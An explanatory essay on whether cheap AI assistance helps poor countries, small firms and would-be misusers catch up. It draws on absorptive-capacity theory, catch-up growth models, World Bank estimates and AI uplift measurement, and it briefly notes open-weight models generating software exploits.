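# Cheap AI and Low-Resource Actors: Catching Up or Falling Further Behind

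## What the question asks

Cheap AI assistance is advice, written work or finished tasks that people get from general-purpose AI models for little or no money. It has spread far beyond the United States since the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists, development agencies and security researchers disagree about who gains most from it, and their debate covers both development and misuse. The development question is whether poor countries, small firms and workers with little training can now do what once took wealth and expertise. The misuse question is whether people who intend harm but lack money and skill can now do it too.

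The non-profit OneDay Health runs 74 health centres in remote parts of Uganda, each staffed by a single nurse trained on guidelines for 30 common illnesses, according to *OneDay Health*, a profile by the DRK Foundation, one of its funders. The organisation is now introducing an AI tool to help with diagnosis. A mother may bring in a child whose fever fits none of the 30 guidelines. An AI model that names the illness may save the child if the clinic has the right drug and the nurse would not have known to use it, but it helps much less if the drug is out of stock. Rural clinics in Africa often run out of tests and medicines, and OneDay Health works on its supply chain as well as training its nurses.

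Suppose a person with no scientific training asks a chat model for help growing a dangerous germ. The model may refuse. If it answers, and the person already has the equipment and practical skill and lacks only instructions, the project comes much closer to working. A person who lacks a laboratory, or the experience to keep a culture alive, gains little from better instructions.

Both cases raise the same economic question, which is whether advice was what the person lacked. Economists call the shortage that limits a result the binding constraint. Relieving it improves the result, while relieving some other shortage changes little. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which discusses how to design trials of AI's help to novices, also treats the technology as a capability that is neutral in itself and becomes risky through someone's intentions and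 actions. A health ministry would like knowledge to be the nurse's binding constraint, while a biosecurity official would like the novice's to be something other than knowledge.

### Who counts as a low-resource actor

A low-resource actor is a country, firm, group or person short of money, equipment, trained people or working institutions, compared with others doing the same thing. The same actor can therefore be low-resource in one comparison and not in another. The Ugandan nurse probably knows more medicine than anyone else in the village but much less than a hospital doctor. A criminal gang with ten good programmers has far more resources than a lone teenager but far fewer than a state intelligence service.

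The usual measure of a country's resources is national income. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) concerns the 6.8 billion people who live in low- and middle-income countries, a category that includes both Brazil and Rwanda. Only 25 countries are classed as low-income. Much of the evidence on "developing countries" comes from countries with higher incomes than these. For example, the World Bank's survey of how firms use AI covered India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States, none of which is a low-income country.

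Low-resource actors also differ in what they lack. The nurse has hands-on training but lacks colleagues, equipment and sometimes drugs, while the would-be attacker may have plenty of money but no skill. A tool that relieves one shortage may not help with the other.

### What cheap AI means at the end of 2026

Most people meet AI as a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6, its latest generation of models, into every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. Free users get GPT-6 Luna, while paying subscribers get GPT-6 Sol. Paying customers had received their first GPT-6 models about a month earlier, according to *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (News Wire, 2026).

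A smartphone helps, but some AI services work without one. The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools built for places where power, connections and devices are scarce. A small model can run offline on a phone or laptop, or a large model in a distant data centre can answer by voice call or text message on a basic handset. EaseHealth, which Crane AI Labs made for health workers in rural Uganda, runs on the device itself. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* explains that a midwife there may face a complicated delivery hours from the nearest hospital, with no reliable internet and no senior doctor available by phone.

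Cheap AI also includes open-weight models. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. A company that hosts a closed model can refuse a request or shut an account, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models trail the frontier, meaning the best models available at a given time, by some months. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes *Open-weight models*, measures the delay regularly. Using an index that combines many tests, it found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. In October it put the delay in computer hacking at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June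 2026, and found that it matched a closed model four months older on narrow hacking tasks, but only one seven months older on longer exercises. The largest models need expensive machines to run at home, but Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year.

An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as web search or other software, whereas a simple chatbot answers one request at a time. An agent therefore gives its user labour as well as advice, at least for work done on a computer. In October 2026 Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3, the open-weight successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. That is a small expense for a criminal gang, but about a quarter of the $4,000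 that OneDay Health spends to open a clinic.

### Substitutes and complements

A substitute is an input that reduces the need for another. Satellite navigation is a substitute for a taxi driver's memory of the streets, because a newcomer with a phone can drive routes that once took years to learn. A complement is an input that makes another more useful. A paved road is a complement to a lorry. If the lorry can make two trips a day on a mud track and ten on a paved road, the paved road makes it five times as productive.

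Who gains when something becomes cheap depends heavily on whether it substitutes for what people lack or makes what they already have more useful. Cheap navigation helps newcomers more than veterans, who already know the way, while a free road helps a lorry owner more than a neighbour with a handcart. AI can do both at once, even for a single person. A nurse's AI tool may stand in for a doctor who is out of reach, but still be useless without medicines, a charged battery and a patient who can afford the visit.

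### Access, use and benefit

Claims about the spread of AI often conflate access, use and benefit. Someone has access to a tool if they could use it, whether or not they do. They benefit if their results are better than they would have been without it.

Many people with access to the internet, which most AI services need, do not use it. About 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, but only 76 per cent are online, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The share online is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that 4 per cent of the world's people have no mobile broadband signal (the coverage gap) and 38 per cent have a signal but do not use it (the usage gap). In the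 low- and middle-income countries that GSMA surveyed, people most often gave cost as the reason for not using it, above all the cost of a device.

Better coverage can even widen the usage gap. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, citing GSMA figures, reports that Africa's coverage gap shrank from 41 per cent of the population in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2024, while the usage gap widened by nearly 20 points to 64 per cent. These figures mean that networks reached about 32 more people in every hundred, but only about 12 more came online. Coverage doesn't give people access if they can't afford a phone, and an entry-level internet device costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about 99 per cent of a month's income, according to Mousa (2026), in *AI won’t be the next leapfrog miracle*.

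How much people use a technology also varies. Economists who study how technologies spread distinguish the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from the intensity of use, how widely and deeply people use it after that. Mobile internet has reached low-income countries, but the average mobile broadband subscription there carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, compared with 20 in high-income countries, according to the ITU.

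Benefit is harder to measure than access or use, and easier to take for granted. The World Bank describes an AI tool that screens photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes. It rejected more than 20 per cent of the pictures that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics did not match the conditions the model was trained on. The clinics had access to the tool and used it, but got no result from those pictures. Even where a tool works as intended, two users can get very different results from it, partly because they differ in what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it.

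### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose a workshop makes 10 tables a month and a factory makes 100. After both start using AI, the workshop makes 20 and the factory makes 150. The relative gap, or the ratio of their outputs, has shrunk, because the factory used to make 10 times as many tables as the workshop and now makes 7.5 times as many. But the absolute gap, or the difference between their outputs, has grown from 90 tables a month to 130, so whether the workshop is catching up depends on which gap is measured.

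The two gaps can also move in the same direction. If the workshop goes from 10 tables to 11 and the factory from 100 to 130, the workshop is better off than before but further behind on both measures. Mousa expects AI to have this effect, widening relative gaps without making anybody poorer in absolute terms.

For misuse, a defender may care less about either gap between novices and experts than about whether a novice has become good enough to succeed.

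One way to catch up is to leapfrog, which means gaining a newer technology's benefits without first building the older systems that richer actors built. Mousa notes that landlines served under 2 per cent of adults across much of sub-Saharan Africa, yet mobile phones reached about half of all adults there within two decades.

### Tacit skill and uplift

Tacit skill is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone.

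Researchers often express uplift as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses the formula U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with AI and H is how well they perform without it. A value of 1 means AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means performance rose fivefold. The ratio doesn't show the starting point. If AI raises novices' success rate from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, their uplift is 5. If it raises trained technicians' rate from 60 in 100 to 90 in 100, their uplift is only 1.5, even though the technicians gained 30 successes per 100 attempts and the novices gained 4.

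The word can also mislead, because it implies improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for this reason. People sometimes do worse with AI, and U is then below 1. Safety researchers mostly use the term for dangerous abilities, but it applies equally well to the nurse's diagnoses.

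### Three answers

One answer is that poor actors will catch up, because expert knowledge is among the things they lack most and they therefore gain most when it becomes nearly free. Another is that the gap will widen, because AI mainly complements money, skill and good organisation, and those who already have these pull further ahead. Others hold that the effect depends on which input is scarcest, so AI helps a great deal where that was knowledge and hardly at all where it was something else. Few people defend only one of these answers. The World Bank is optimistic but lists many complements that AI needs, and Mousa argues both that the gains will go to the better-off and that the real bottlenecks in poor countries often lie elsewhere.

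For low-resource actors to catch up with richer ones, cheap AI would have to replace three things they tend to lack, or make them unnecessary. The first is capital, meaning the buildings, machines and power lines that work requires and the money to pay for them. The second is institutions, the organisations and rules people can rely on, such as banks, courts, schools and a health service that restocks the shelves. M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money system, is a well-known case of a technology doing part of an institution's job. The third is tacit skill, which the nurse has built up over years of seeing patients and the novice with the germ has not begun to acquire.

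## Absorptive capacity: why equal access gives unequal results

Two firms can read the same journals and attend the same trade fairs, yet only one may profit. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) traces the difference to what each firm already knows. It describes absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. The paper is about industrial research in the United States, but its argument also applies to cheap AI. A workshop in Kampala and a factory in Ohio can consult a chatbot for outside knowledge at the same price, but what each gets out of it may depend on what its people knew beforehand.

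### Recognise, assimilate, apply

The owner of a furniture workshop who reads about a new glue will recognize its value only if she already knows that her joints fail in damp weather because of the old glue. To assimilate what she reads, she has to understand curing times and clamping pressure. To apply it, she has to know her shop well enough to rearrange the work around a slower glue, and her customers well enough to guess who would pay for a table that can stand outdoors. Each step draws on knowledge she had before she read the article.

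Cohen and Levinthal took this point from psychology. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold, so someone who knows more concepts in a field learns more from the same lesson. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Practice also matters, because people who drop a type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next type. Someone who lets a chatbot do a task gets the result without that practice.

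A firm's absorptive capacity also depends on how knowledge spreads among its staff. Many firms rely on a gatekeeper, a person who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. An AI model can do much of this job for almost nothing, since it can put a technical paper into plain words and answer follow-up questions. But Cohen and Levinthal thought a good gatekeeper was often not enough, because colleagues need the background knowledge to understand the explanation and act on it.

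They also doubted that a firm could simply buy this capacity by hiring experts. Much of the knowledge that makes outside ideas useful is about the firm itself, such as its routines and who can solve which problem, and newcomers learn it only by working there. A general-purpose AI model also lacks this knowledge unless somebody supplies it.

The same paper also gives a reason for optimism. If outside knowledge can be assimilated without specialised expertise, a firm's own research does not help it absorb that knowledge, and firms that have done no research are at no disadvantage. Cohen and Levinthal expected innovations built into equipment to spread faster than those that need a knowledgeable user, and they gave "user friendly" computers as an example. A chatbot that answers in everyday language is a good deal easier to use than those computers were. It would help the workshop owner most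 with curing times, and it might well suggest a new glue if she asked why her joints fail, but she would still have to notice the failures and think to ask.

### How a firm stops noticing what it is missing

Absorptive capacity is cumulative. A firm that learns a field this year can more easily learn next year's developments, and its managers can better judge which ones will matter and where to invest next. If the firm stops investing, it loses both advantages.

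Cohen and Levinthal used "lockout" for the extreme case, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information from it, however valuable. Its managers miss the early signs that would have changed their minds about the field. If they change their minds later, catching up costs more, and staying out may be the sensible choice. When calculators went from electromechanical parts to electronics, some makers left the industry.

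Cheap AI might reduce lockout by making it easier to start late, because a firm that ignored a field for ten years can now get a decent briefing in an afternoon. It is less clear that AI helps with the earlier problem of nobody in the firm thinking the field is worth learning about.

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal looked for signs of it in research budgets. If firms do research partly to understand other people's research, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to take in. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in the mid-1970s, along with a survey of research managers, who rated how much various sciences mattered to progress in their industry. Where managers rated basic sciences such as physics and chemistry as more relevant, firms spent more on research relative to sales. Higher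 ratings for the applied sciences, which are closer to a firm's immediate needs and so take less effort to use, had no such effect, and the combined estimate for them was slightly negative.

The result fits the theory, but it concerns firms' spending, not how much they learned. Computer science was also an exception, because it is an applied science but its estimate resembled those for the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal explained this after the fact by how fast the field was moving. They may be right, but their explanation also shows how easily the theory can be adjusted to fit an unexpected result.

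### From firms to countries

Economists had made similar arguments about countries for decades. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that a latecomer may industrialise faster because it is backward, and in a different way from the rich countries before it. One reason is that it has more techniques to borrow, which others have already paid to develop. Another, as Fishlow (2003) explains in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, is that latecomers find substitutes for what they lack. Britain industrialised largely through private markets. Germany, starting later, was short of capital and relied on large banks to supply it to industry. In Russia, which was more backward still, the state took a more direct role. M-Pesa is a recent substitute of this sort.

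Gerschenkron drew his examples mostly from countries that had succeeded. Fishlow notes that he treated Austria as a failure but gave failures no central place in his theory. Fishlow also notes that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the domestic groups competing to control the state, which was supposed to provide the substitutes.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained how borrowing technology speeds growth. Suppose a factory in the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine that was the best available when the factory bought it. The new machine brings 20 years of progress. If a factory in a poorer country replaces a machine of the same age that was already 20 years out of date when it arrived, it gains 40 years of progress at once. The further behind a country is, the bigger the jump available to it, and the jumps shrink as it catches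 up. Abramovitz then added a condition to this argument.

Abramovitz's condition was "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. He meant mainly technical competence, for which years of schooling are a rough measure, and institutions such as banks that can finance large firms. Whatever held a country back in the past tends to hold it back when it tries to borrow technology. He therefore argued that a country's potential for rapid growth is strongest when it is technologically backward but socially advanced.

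Abramovitz tested catch-up on 16 countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries that started with the lowest productivity grew fastest, almost without exception; the correlation between their ranking in 1870 and their ranking by later growth was −0.97. But he pointed out that all 16 had become rich by the end, and he doubted that a wider sample would show the same pattern. Even within this sample, the followers as a group made no net gain on the United States in more than a century. He put this down partly to America's large market and abundant resources, which suited the technology of the time. He also argued that social capability can grow as people use new technology and adapt their schools and firms to it, so a country that is poorly equipped at the start need not stay that way.

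### A model of catching up

Twenty years earlier, Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had put schooling and borrowing into a single equation. They started from American farmers. Those with more education tended to adopt profitable new methods earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because they could tell promising ideas from unpromising ones. A farmer who gets little out of the technical journals is wise to wait until better-educated friends have tried the new method and prospered. They admitted that part of the pattern may have another cause, since prosperous and progressive families could better afford to educate their sons. (The spread of new seeds in India later gave economists another chance to study the question.)

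In the model, T is the frontier, the level of technology a country would reach if it adopted every known technique at once, and A is the level it actually uses. The frontier grows at a constant rate g. The follower's technology grows like this:

growth rate of A = c(h) × (T − A) / A

Here h is average schooling, and c(h) rises with it. Multiplying both sides by A shows that the follower gains c × (T − A) each year, so it closes a fixed share, c, of its distance from the frontier. If c is 2 per cent, the follower closes 2 per cent of that distance every year, while the frontier keeps moving away.

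The follower settles where these two movements balance. If it is far behind, (T − A)/A is large, so it grows faster than the frontier and narrows the gap. If it is close, it grows more slowly than the frontier and slips back. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the frontier, which means:

g = c × (T − A) / A = c × (T/A − 1)

T/A = 1 + g/c = (c + g)/c

A/T = c / (c + g)

So a country with little schooling eventually grows as fast as the leader but stays at a lower level. With c and g both at 2 per cent, the follower settles at half the frontier level.

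AI could raise g by speeding up discovery in the leading countries, and it could raise c by making followers better at finding, understanding and using others' discoveries.

| What AI does | c | g | Where the follower settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | one half of the frontier |
| Speeds up the frontier only | 2% | 4% | one third |
| Doubles both rates | 4% | 4% | one half |
| Doubles g and quadruples c | 8% | 4% | two thirds |
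| Quadruples c only | 8% | 2% | four fifths |

The follower's relative position depends only on the ratio of c to g, so it improves if AI raises c by a larger proportion than g. Much of the argument over whether poor countries will catch up is about which of the two rises proportionally more. Neither rapid progress at the frontier nor evidence that people in poor countries find AI useful settles that question.

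In the model, a faster frontier never makes the follower poorer than it would have been. In the second row of the table, the follower's own growth rises from 2 to 4 per cent a year as it falls from a half to a third of the frontier. Mousa expects this pattern from AI.

The absolute gap can grow while the relative gap shrinks. Suppose the frontier starts at 100 and the follower at 50, and c rises to 8 per cent and g to 4 per cent. After ten years the frontier is at about 149 and the follower at about 92. The follower has risen from 50 to 62 per cent of the frontier, but the absolute gap has grown from 50 to 57.

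The follower's share moves towards its new resting point at a rate of c + g a year. It takes about 12 years to go half the distance in the second row and about 6 in the fourth. National productivity figures from the first few years of cheap AI will therefore mostly reflect where countries stood before.

Nelson and Phelps concluded that the return to education is higher when technology advances faster. Suppose better schooling raises c, the rate at which a follower closes its gap with the frontier, from 2 to 2.2 per cent. The follower's long-run level of technology then rises by about 5 per cent if g, the frontier's growth rate, is 2 per cent, and by about 6.5 per cent if g is 4 per cent. A country that expected AI to speed up the frontier would then have a reason to spend more on schools. The conclusion might fail if AI could sort good ideas from bad, which is what schooling does in the model,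 because c would then rise even where schooling is scarce. But if people need schooling to tell a chatbot's good advice from its bad advice, c rises most in countries that already have schooling.

The effect of AI on the gap between follower countries depends on whether it raises c for all of them or only for the better-schooled ones. With g at 2 per cent, a country with c at 2 per cent settles at 50 per cent of the frontier, and one with c at 8 per cent settles at 80 per cent. If AI doubles c for both, they settle at 67 and 89 per cent, and the weaker country gains ground because the stronger one was already close to the frontier. If AI doubles c only for the better-schooled country, that country rises to 89 per cent while the weaker one stays at 50.

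Nelson and Phelps called their models excessively simple. The models take as given both the rate at which the frontier advances and the amount of schooling a country has. They also treat technology as a single number. This leaves out the possibility that the steps of a job multiply one another, so that one bad step lowers the value of the others, and it does not separate the adoption lag from the intensity of use.

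### A threshold below which followers fall away

In the Nelson and Phelps model, every country with some schooling eventually grows as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, asked what happens if great distance makes borrowing harder. A backward country may have more to copy, but a technique designed for places with plenty of machinery and few workers may be of little use where the proportions are reversed. The change to the equation is small. The distance is divided by T instead of A:

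growth rate of A = c(h) × (T − A) / T

The fraction can no longer exceed 1, so a country cannot grow faster than c by borrowing, however far behind it is. (Benhabib and Spiegel also add a term for a country's own inventions, which rises with schooling too. The next example leaves it out.) If the frontier grows faster than c, the follower's share of the frontier shrinks towards zero.

A follower with c at 3 per cent settles at a third of the frontier when g is 2 per cent. If AI doubles g to 4 per cent and does nothing for c, the follower still grows at close to 3 per cent a year, but its share of the frontier eventually shrinks by about 1 per cent a year without limit. In the original model, the same follower would have settled at 43 per cent. If AI also raises c to 8 per cent, the follower settles at half the frontier. A country therefore needs more schooling to avoid falling ever further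 behind when the frontier grows faster.

Benhabib and Spiegel estimated an equation that allows for both patterns, using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't account for. The results favoured the version with a threshold. The preferred estimate in their 2002 draft put the threshold for 1960 at an average of 1.78 years of schooling among people over 25. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. The five that grew faster were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

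Twenty-two of the 27 countries below the threshold (81 per cent) fell behind the United States, but so did 29 of the 56 other countries (52 per cent). The difference is substantial, but the threshold does not divide countries cleanly into two groups. The figure of 29 comes from the draft's country-by-country list of growth rates, in which only 32 countries outgrew the United States, although the draft's text gives 49 of the 84.

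The estimated 1960 threshold also varies with the equation used, from 1.29 to 2.75 years of schooling. When Benhabib and Spiegel controlled for climate, life expectancy, openness to trade and other differences between countries, the catch-up effect remained, but the separate effect of schooling weakened, and in some versions they could not rule out the original model.

By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling and the model implied faster growth at the frontier. Most poor countries had increased schooling by much more, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger remained below the threshold. If that is right, lack of basic schooling no longer shuts many countries out of borrowing technology altogether. If AI sharply sped up growth at the frontier, the threshold could rise enough to put some of them back below it.

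Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, found a similar pattern in the technology that American multinationals transferred to 40 countries between 1966 and 1994. The transfers raised productivity growth in the developed countries but not in the less developed ones, and Xu concluded that a country needs a minimum level of education to benefit. The multinationals operated in both groups of countries, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference.

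### Can anyone measure it?

The main objection to this explanation is that absorptive capacity may just be a name for whatever makes some actors succeed. South Korea's productivity grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1960 and 1995, while Zambia's fell. Inferring from those figures that South Korea had more social capability does not explain why its productivity grew faster. Abramovitz recognised this problem, writing that the trouble with social capability is that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it".

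Research on firms has the same problem. In *Absorptive Capacity*, van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) reviewed the work that followed Cohen and Levinthal and concluded that the number of studies was growing faster than knowledge of the subject. The concept covers so much, from basic skills to communication between departments, that researchers pick a few components, often the ones they have data for, so two studies of absorptive capacity may measure quite different things.

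The best way to make absorptive capacity a testable explanation is to measure it before the outcome. Benhabib and Spiegel used schooling in 1960 to predict growth after 1960, and their predictions were wrong for five of their 27 countries. Cohen and Levinthal also made a testable prediction about which industries would spend more on research. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) found that schooling explained little of countries' growth when they treated it as an ordinary input, like machinery, but that it helped explain it when they treated schooling as a driver of productivity growth.

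That answers the charge of circularity only for schooling, which is a crude proxy for absorptive capacity. Years of schooling don't measure how much people learned, and countries with more schooling in 1960 also tended to differ in other ways, including health and politics. Several countries, among them Ghana, Nepal and Togo, increased their average schooling more than fivefold between 1960 and 1995, so the 1960 figure is a poor guide to the later decades. Using the average over the whole period fixes that, but the average may partly be a result of growth, because countries that grow can afford more schools. Benhabib and Spiegel tried both and got similar thresholds, 1.78 years with initial schooling and 1.63 with the average.

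Experiments offer a cleaner test than comparisons between countries. A researcher can measure what people know, randomly choose who gets an AI tool, and see whether those who knew more at the start gain more from it.

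## The case that cheap AI helps poor actors catch up

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, makes the fullest case for catching up. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword that AI could bring medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people who lack them, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". His claim is about access to expert help, not a forecast that poor countries will reach rich countries' incomes in ten years.

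The argument is that poor countries are badly short of experts, and training more takes a generation. AI can do part of the experts' work at very little cost per use, is spreading faster than earlier technologies, and can run on phones that people already own. Poor countries have the largest shortage to fill, so they stand to gain a great deal. Gill also warns against waiting. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century.

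### A shortage that schools cannot fill quickly

Many poor countries have too few health workers, agronomists and tax officials. Training a doctor takes almost ten years. According to the World Bank, a country that decides today to expand its professional workforce will wait a generation for the full results, and meanwhile the training competes for money with other government spending.

AI can take over some of the tasks that experts do, though it does not produce more experts. Earlier machines could do only tasks that somebody could write rules for. A programmer could write rules for adding up a payroll, but not for identifying a maize plant's disease from a blurry photograph. An extension officer, a government adviser who visits farms, can often identify the disease using skill that is hard to put into words. An AI model learns the patterns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules.

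Cheap AI can stretch a short supply of experts. A junior extension officer with an AI tool can identify pests and interpret soil readings, which leaves the agronomist free for harder problems. Some jobs may also need less training than before. The World Bank suggests that a policy analyst could work as a traffic planner if simulation tools handled the technical parts. Experts can work faster too, for example when a teacher uses AI to mark homework. AI can also make equipment more useful, for instance by analysing the sales records from a small shop's till when the owner has no time to do so.

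The Bank expects the biggest gains where skill is scarcest. To see why, suppose the advisers in a poor district can answer 10 farmers' questions a day, and those in a rich district can answer 500. An AI tool that answers another 200 a day in each district would give the poor district 21 times as much advice as before and the rich district only 1.4 times as much. Harvests will not rise in proportion if the farmers also lack fertiliser or water.

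### Low prices and small models

A few companies pay to build the most advanced systems, and everyone else pays only to use them. The price of a given amount of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents in 2024, according to the World Bank. Over the same period, the size of the smallest model with that ability fell from 540 billion parameters (weights) to 3.8 billion. A model with more than 100 billion parameters typically needs a data centre and a constant internet connection, but one with fewer than 10 billion can run offline on a laptop or phone.

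The Bank's examples of "small AI" show what this makes possible. Nuru runs offline on a phone and diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf. PROMPTS answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili by text message. People use Ask Viamo Anything by dialling a local number on a basic phone, so they don't need internet access or the ability to read.

Small models can do less than large ones and fail more often in conditions unlike those in their training data, so the Bank wants a much higher standard for a tool that screens for disease than for one that handles everyday tasks. Private companies may not build such tools at all, because the people who would benefit most are often unable to pay for them.

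The internet took six years longer to reach 3 per cent of people in developing countries than in rich ones, while ChatGPT took only five months longer, by the World Bank's count of devices. But ChatGPT spread among people who already had devices and connections, which had taken decades to provide. Reaching 3 per cent of a population that way is a much smaller achievement than building the network.

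### Which jobs AI could do and which it could improve

The World Bank also expects poorer countries to lose a smaller share of their jobs to AI. According to its press release (World Bank, 2026), generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could make another 16.2 per cent of jobs more productive in the poorer group, compared with 18.7 per cent in the richer group. That is about 3.6 jobs improved for every job at risk in the poorer countries, and 1.3 in the richer ones. The difference arises largely because more people in poorer countries do manual work, which generative AI cannot do.

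Gill's foreword gives a wider gap for automation, with under a tenth of jobs affected in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure fits the 4.5 per cent, but the second is far above 14.2 per cent. Adding the jobs that AI could improve raises the high-income total only to 32.9 per cent, still short of a third. The lower figures are safer to use because the World Bank's overview and press release both give them.

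These estimates describe what AI could do with the tasks in today's jobs, not what employers will choose. Shops in poor countries, for example, rarely install cashierless checkouts, because cashiers cost less than the sensors and software.

Low exposure also limits the gains. About 79 per cent of jobs in the poorer countries are in neither category, compared with 67 per cent in the richer ones, so AI changes less of the poorer economies. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Developing economies' lead in growth therefore shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates lasted, the ratio of advanced to developing economies' total output would halve in about 25 years without AI and in about 56 years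 with it.

This result is awkward for the view that AI helps poor countries catch up, because it comes from the most optimistic scenario of the institution making that case. The Bank argues that poor countries can change the outcome by adopting AI faster. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies, which leaves about a third for causes that are harder to change, such as the mix of jobs.

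### Can AI raise absorptive capacity?

A farmer who buys improved seed still has to learn from somebody how far apart to plant it, and the owner of a broken generator has to find someone who understands generators. A chatbot can supply some of that knowledge. It can explain the seed or the generator in the farmer's own language, simplify the explanation if she doesn't follow, and answer further questions. It can also explain how to use a chatbot. If this works, AI raises absorptive capacity, which technologies like seed and generators cannot do.

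The World Bank comes close to saying that cheap AI helps poor actors catch up when it points out that people can use chatbots in plain language without technical training. FarmerChat, from the organisation Digital Green, reaches thousands of farmers in South Asia and Africa. It answers questions in several local languages and diagnoses crop problems from uploaded photographs.

If the claim is right, c, the catch-up rate in Nelson and Phelps's model, would no longer depend only on schooling. Suppose an AI tutor adds two percentage points to c everywhere, while the frontier grows at 2 per cent a year. A poorly schooled country with c at 2 per cent would eventually rise from 50 to 67 per cent of the frontier, while a better-schooled one with c at 8 per cent would rise only from 80 to 83 per cent. The poorly schooled country gains much more because the tutor provides teaching that its schools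 did not.

Some evidence fits this picture. First-time callers to Ask Viamo Anything in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia typically have one exchange, on one or two topics. After five to ten uses, they have about five exchanges on three to five topics. They seem to be learning to get more out of the service, but callers who found it useless presumably gave up, which would also raise the average.

Other evidence weakens this case. An AI business adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only owners who were already doing well, which is hard to reconcile with a tutor that helps the least prepared most. AI models also explain things less well in many of the languages that the argument depends on. In tests that the World Bank cites, models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. Newer models are closing some of that gap and do increasingly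 well in Mali's 13 official languages. The Bank also sees early signs in classrooms that students are letting AI do their thinking for them, which better models cannot solve. If the habit lasts, AI could lower absorptive capacity in the people it was meant to teach.

### If agents do the work

A stronger version of the argument does not depend on learning. The furniture maker in the previous section had to understand curing times before she could use a new glue. If an agent keeps her accounts, answers her customers and orders her timber, she has to say what she wants and judge whether she got it, but she does not have to know how to do the work. In effect, she can hire office staff that only a larger firm could have afforded. Cohen and Levinthal expected user-friendly computers to spread fast, and agents reduce what the user needs to know much further.

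People with little programming experience can already build software by describing it in everyday language. The World Bank cites research in which the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every seven months. If this continues, a country's schooling might matter much less for how quickly it catches up.

Judging the result can still take expertise. Programmers can test whether software runs, which the Bank thinks is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in programming. But the furniture maker may not find out for a year that her agent filled in a tax return wrongly.

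The main reply to the argument from agents is that much of the value may go to AI companies or customers instead of the workshop. Suppose an accountant charges the workshop $100 a month, and an agent that does the same work costs its provider $5. If several companies offer equally good agents, competition pushes the price towards $5 and the workshop saves nearly $95. If only one company has a good agent, it can charge $90, and the workshop saves $10. The accountant loses $100 either way, and whatever the provider earns probably goes abroad, since the companies that control the most advanced systems are mainly in the United States and China. The saving also doesn't make the workshop more profitable than its rivals for long, because they can rent the same agent. If they cut their prices, the benefit passes to furniture buyers.

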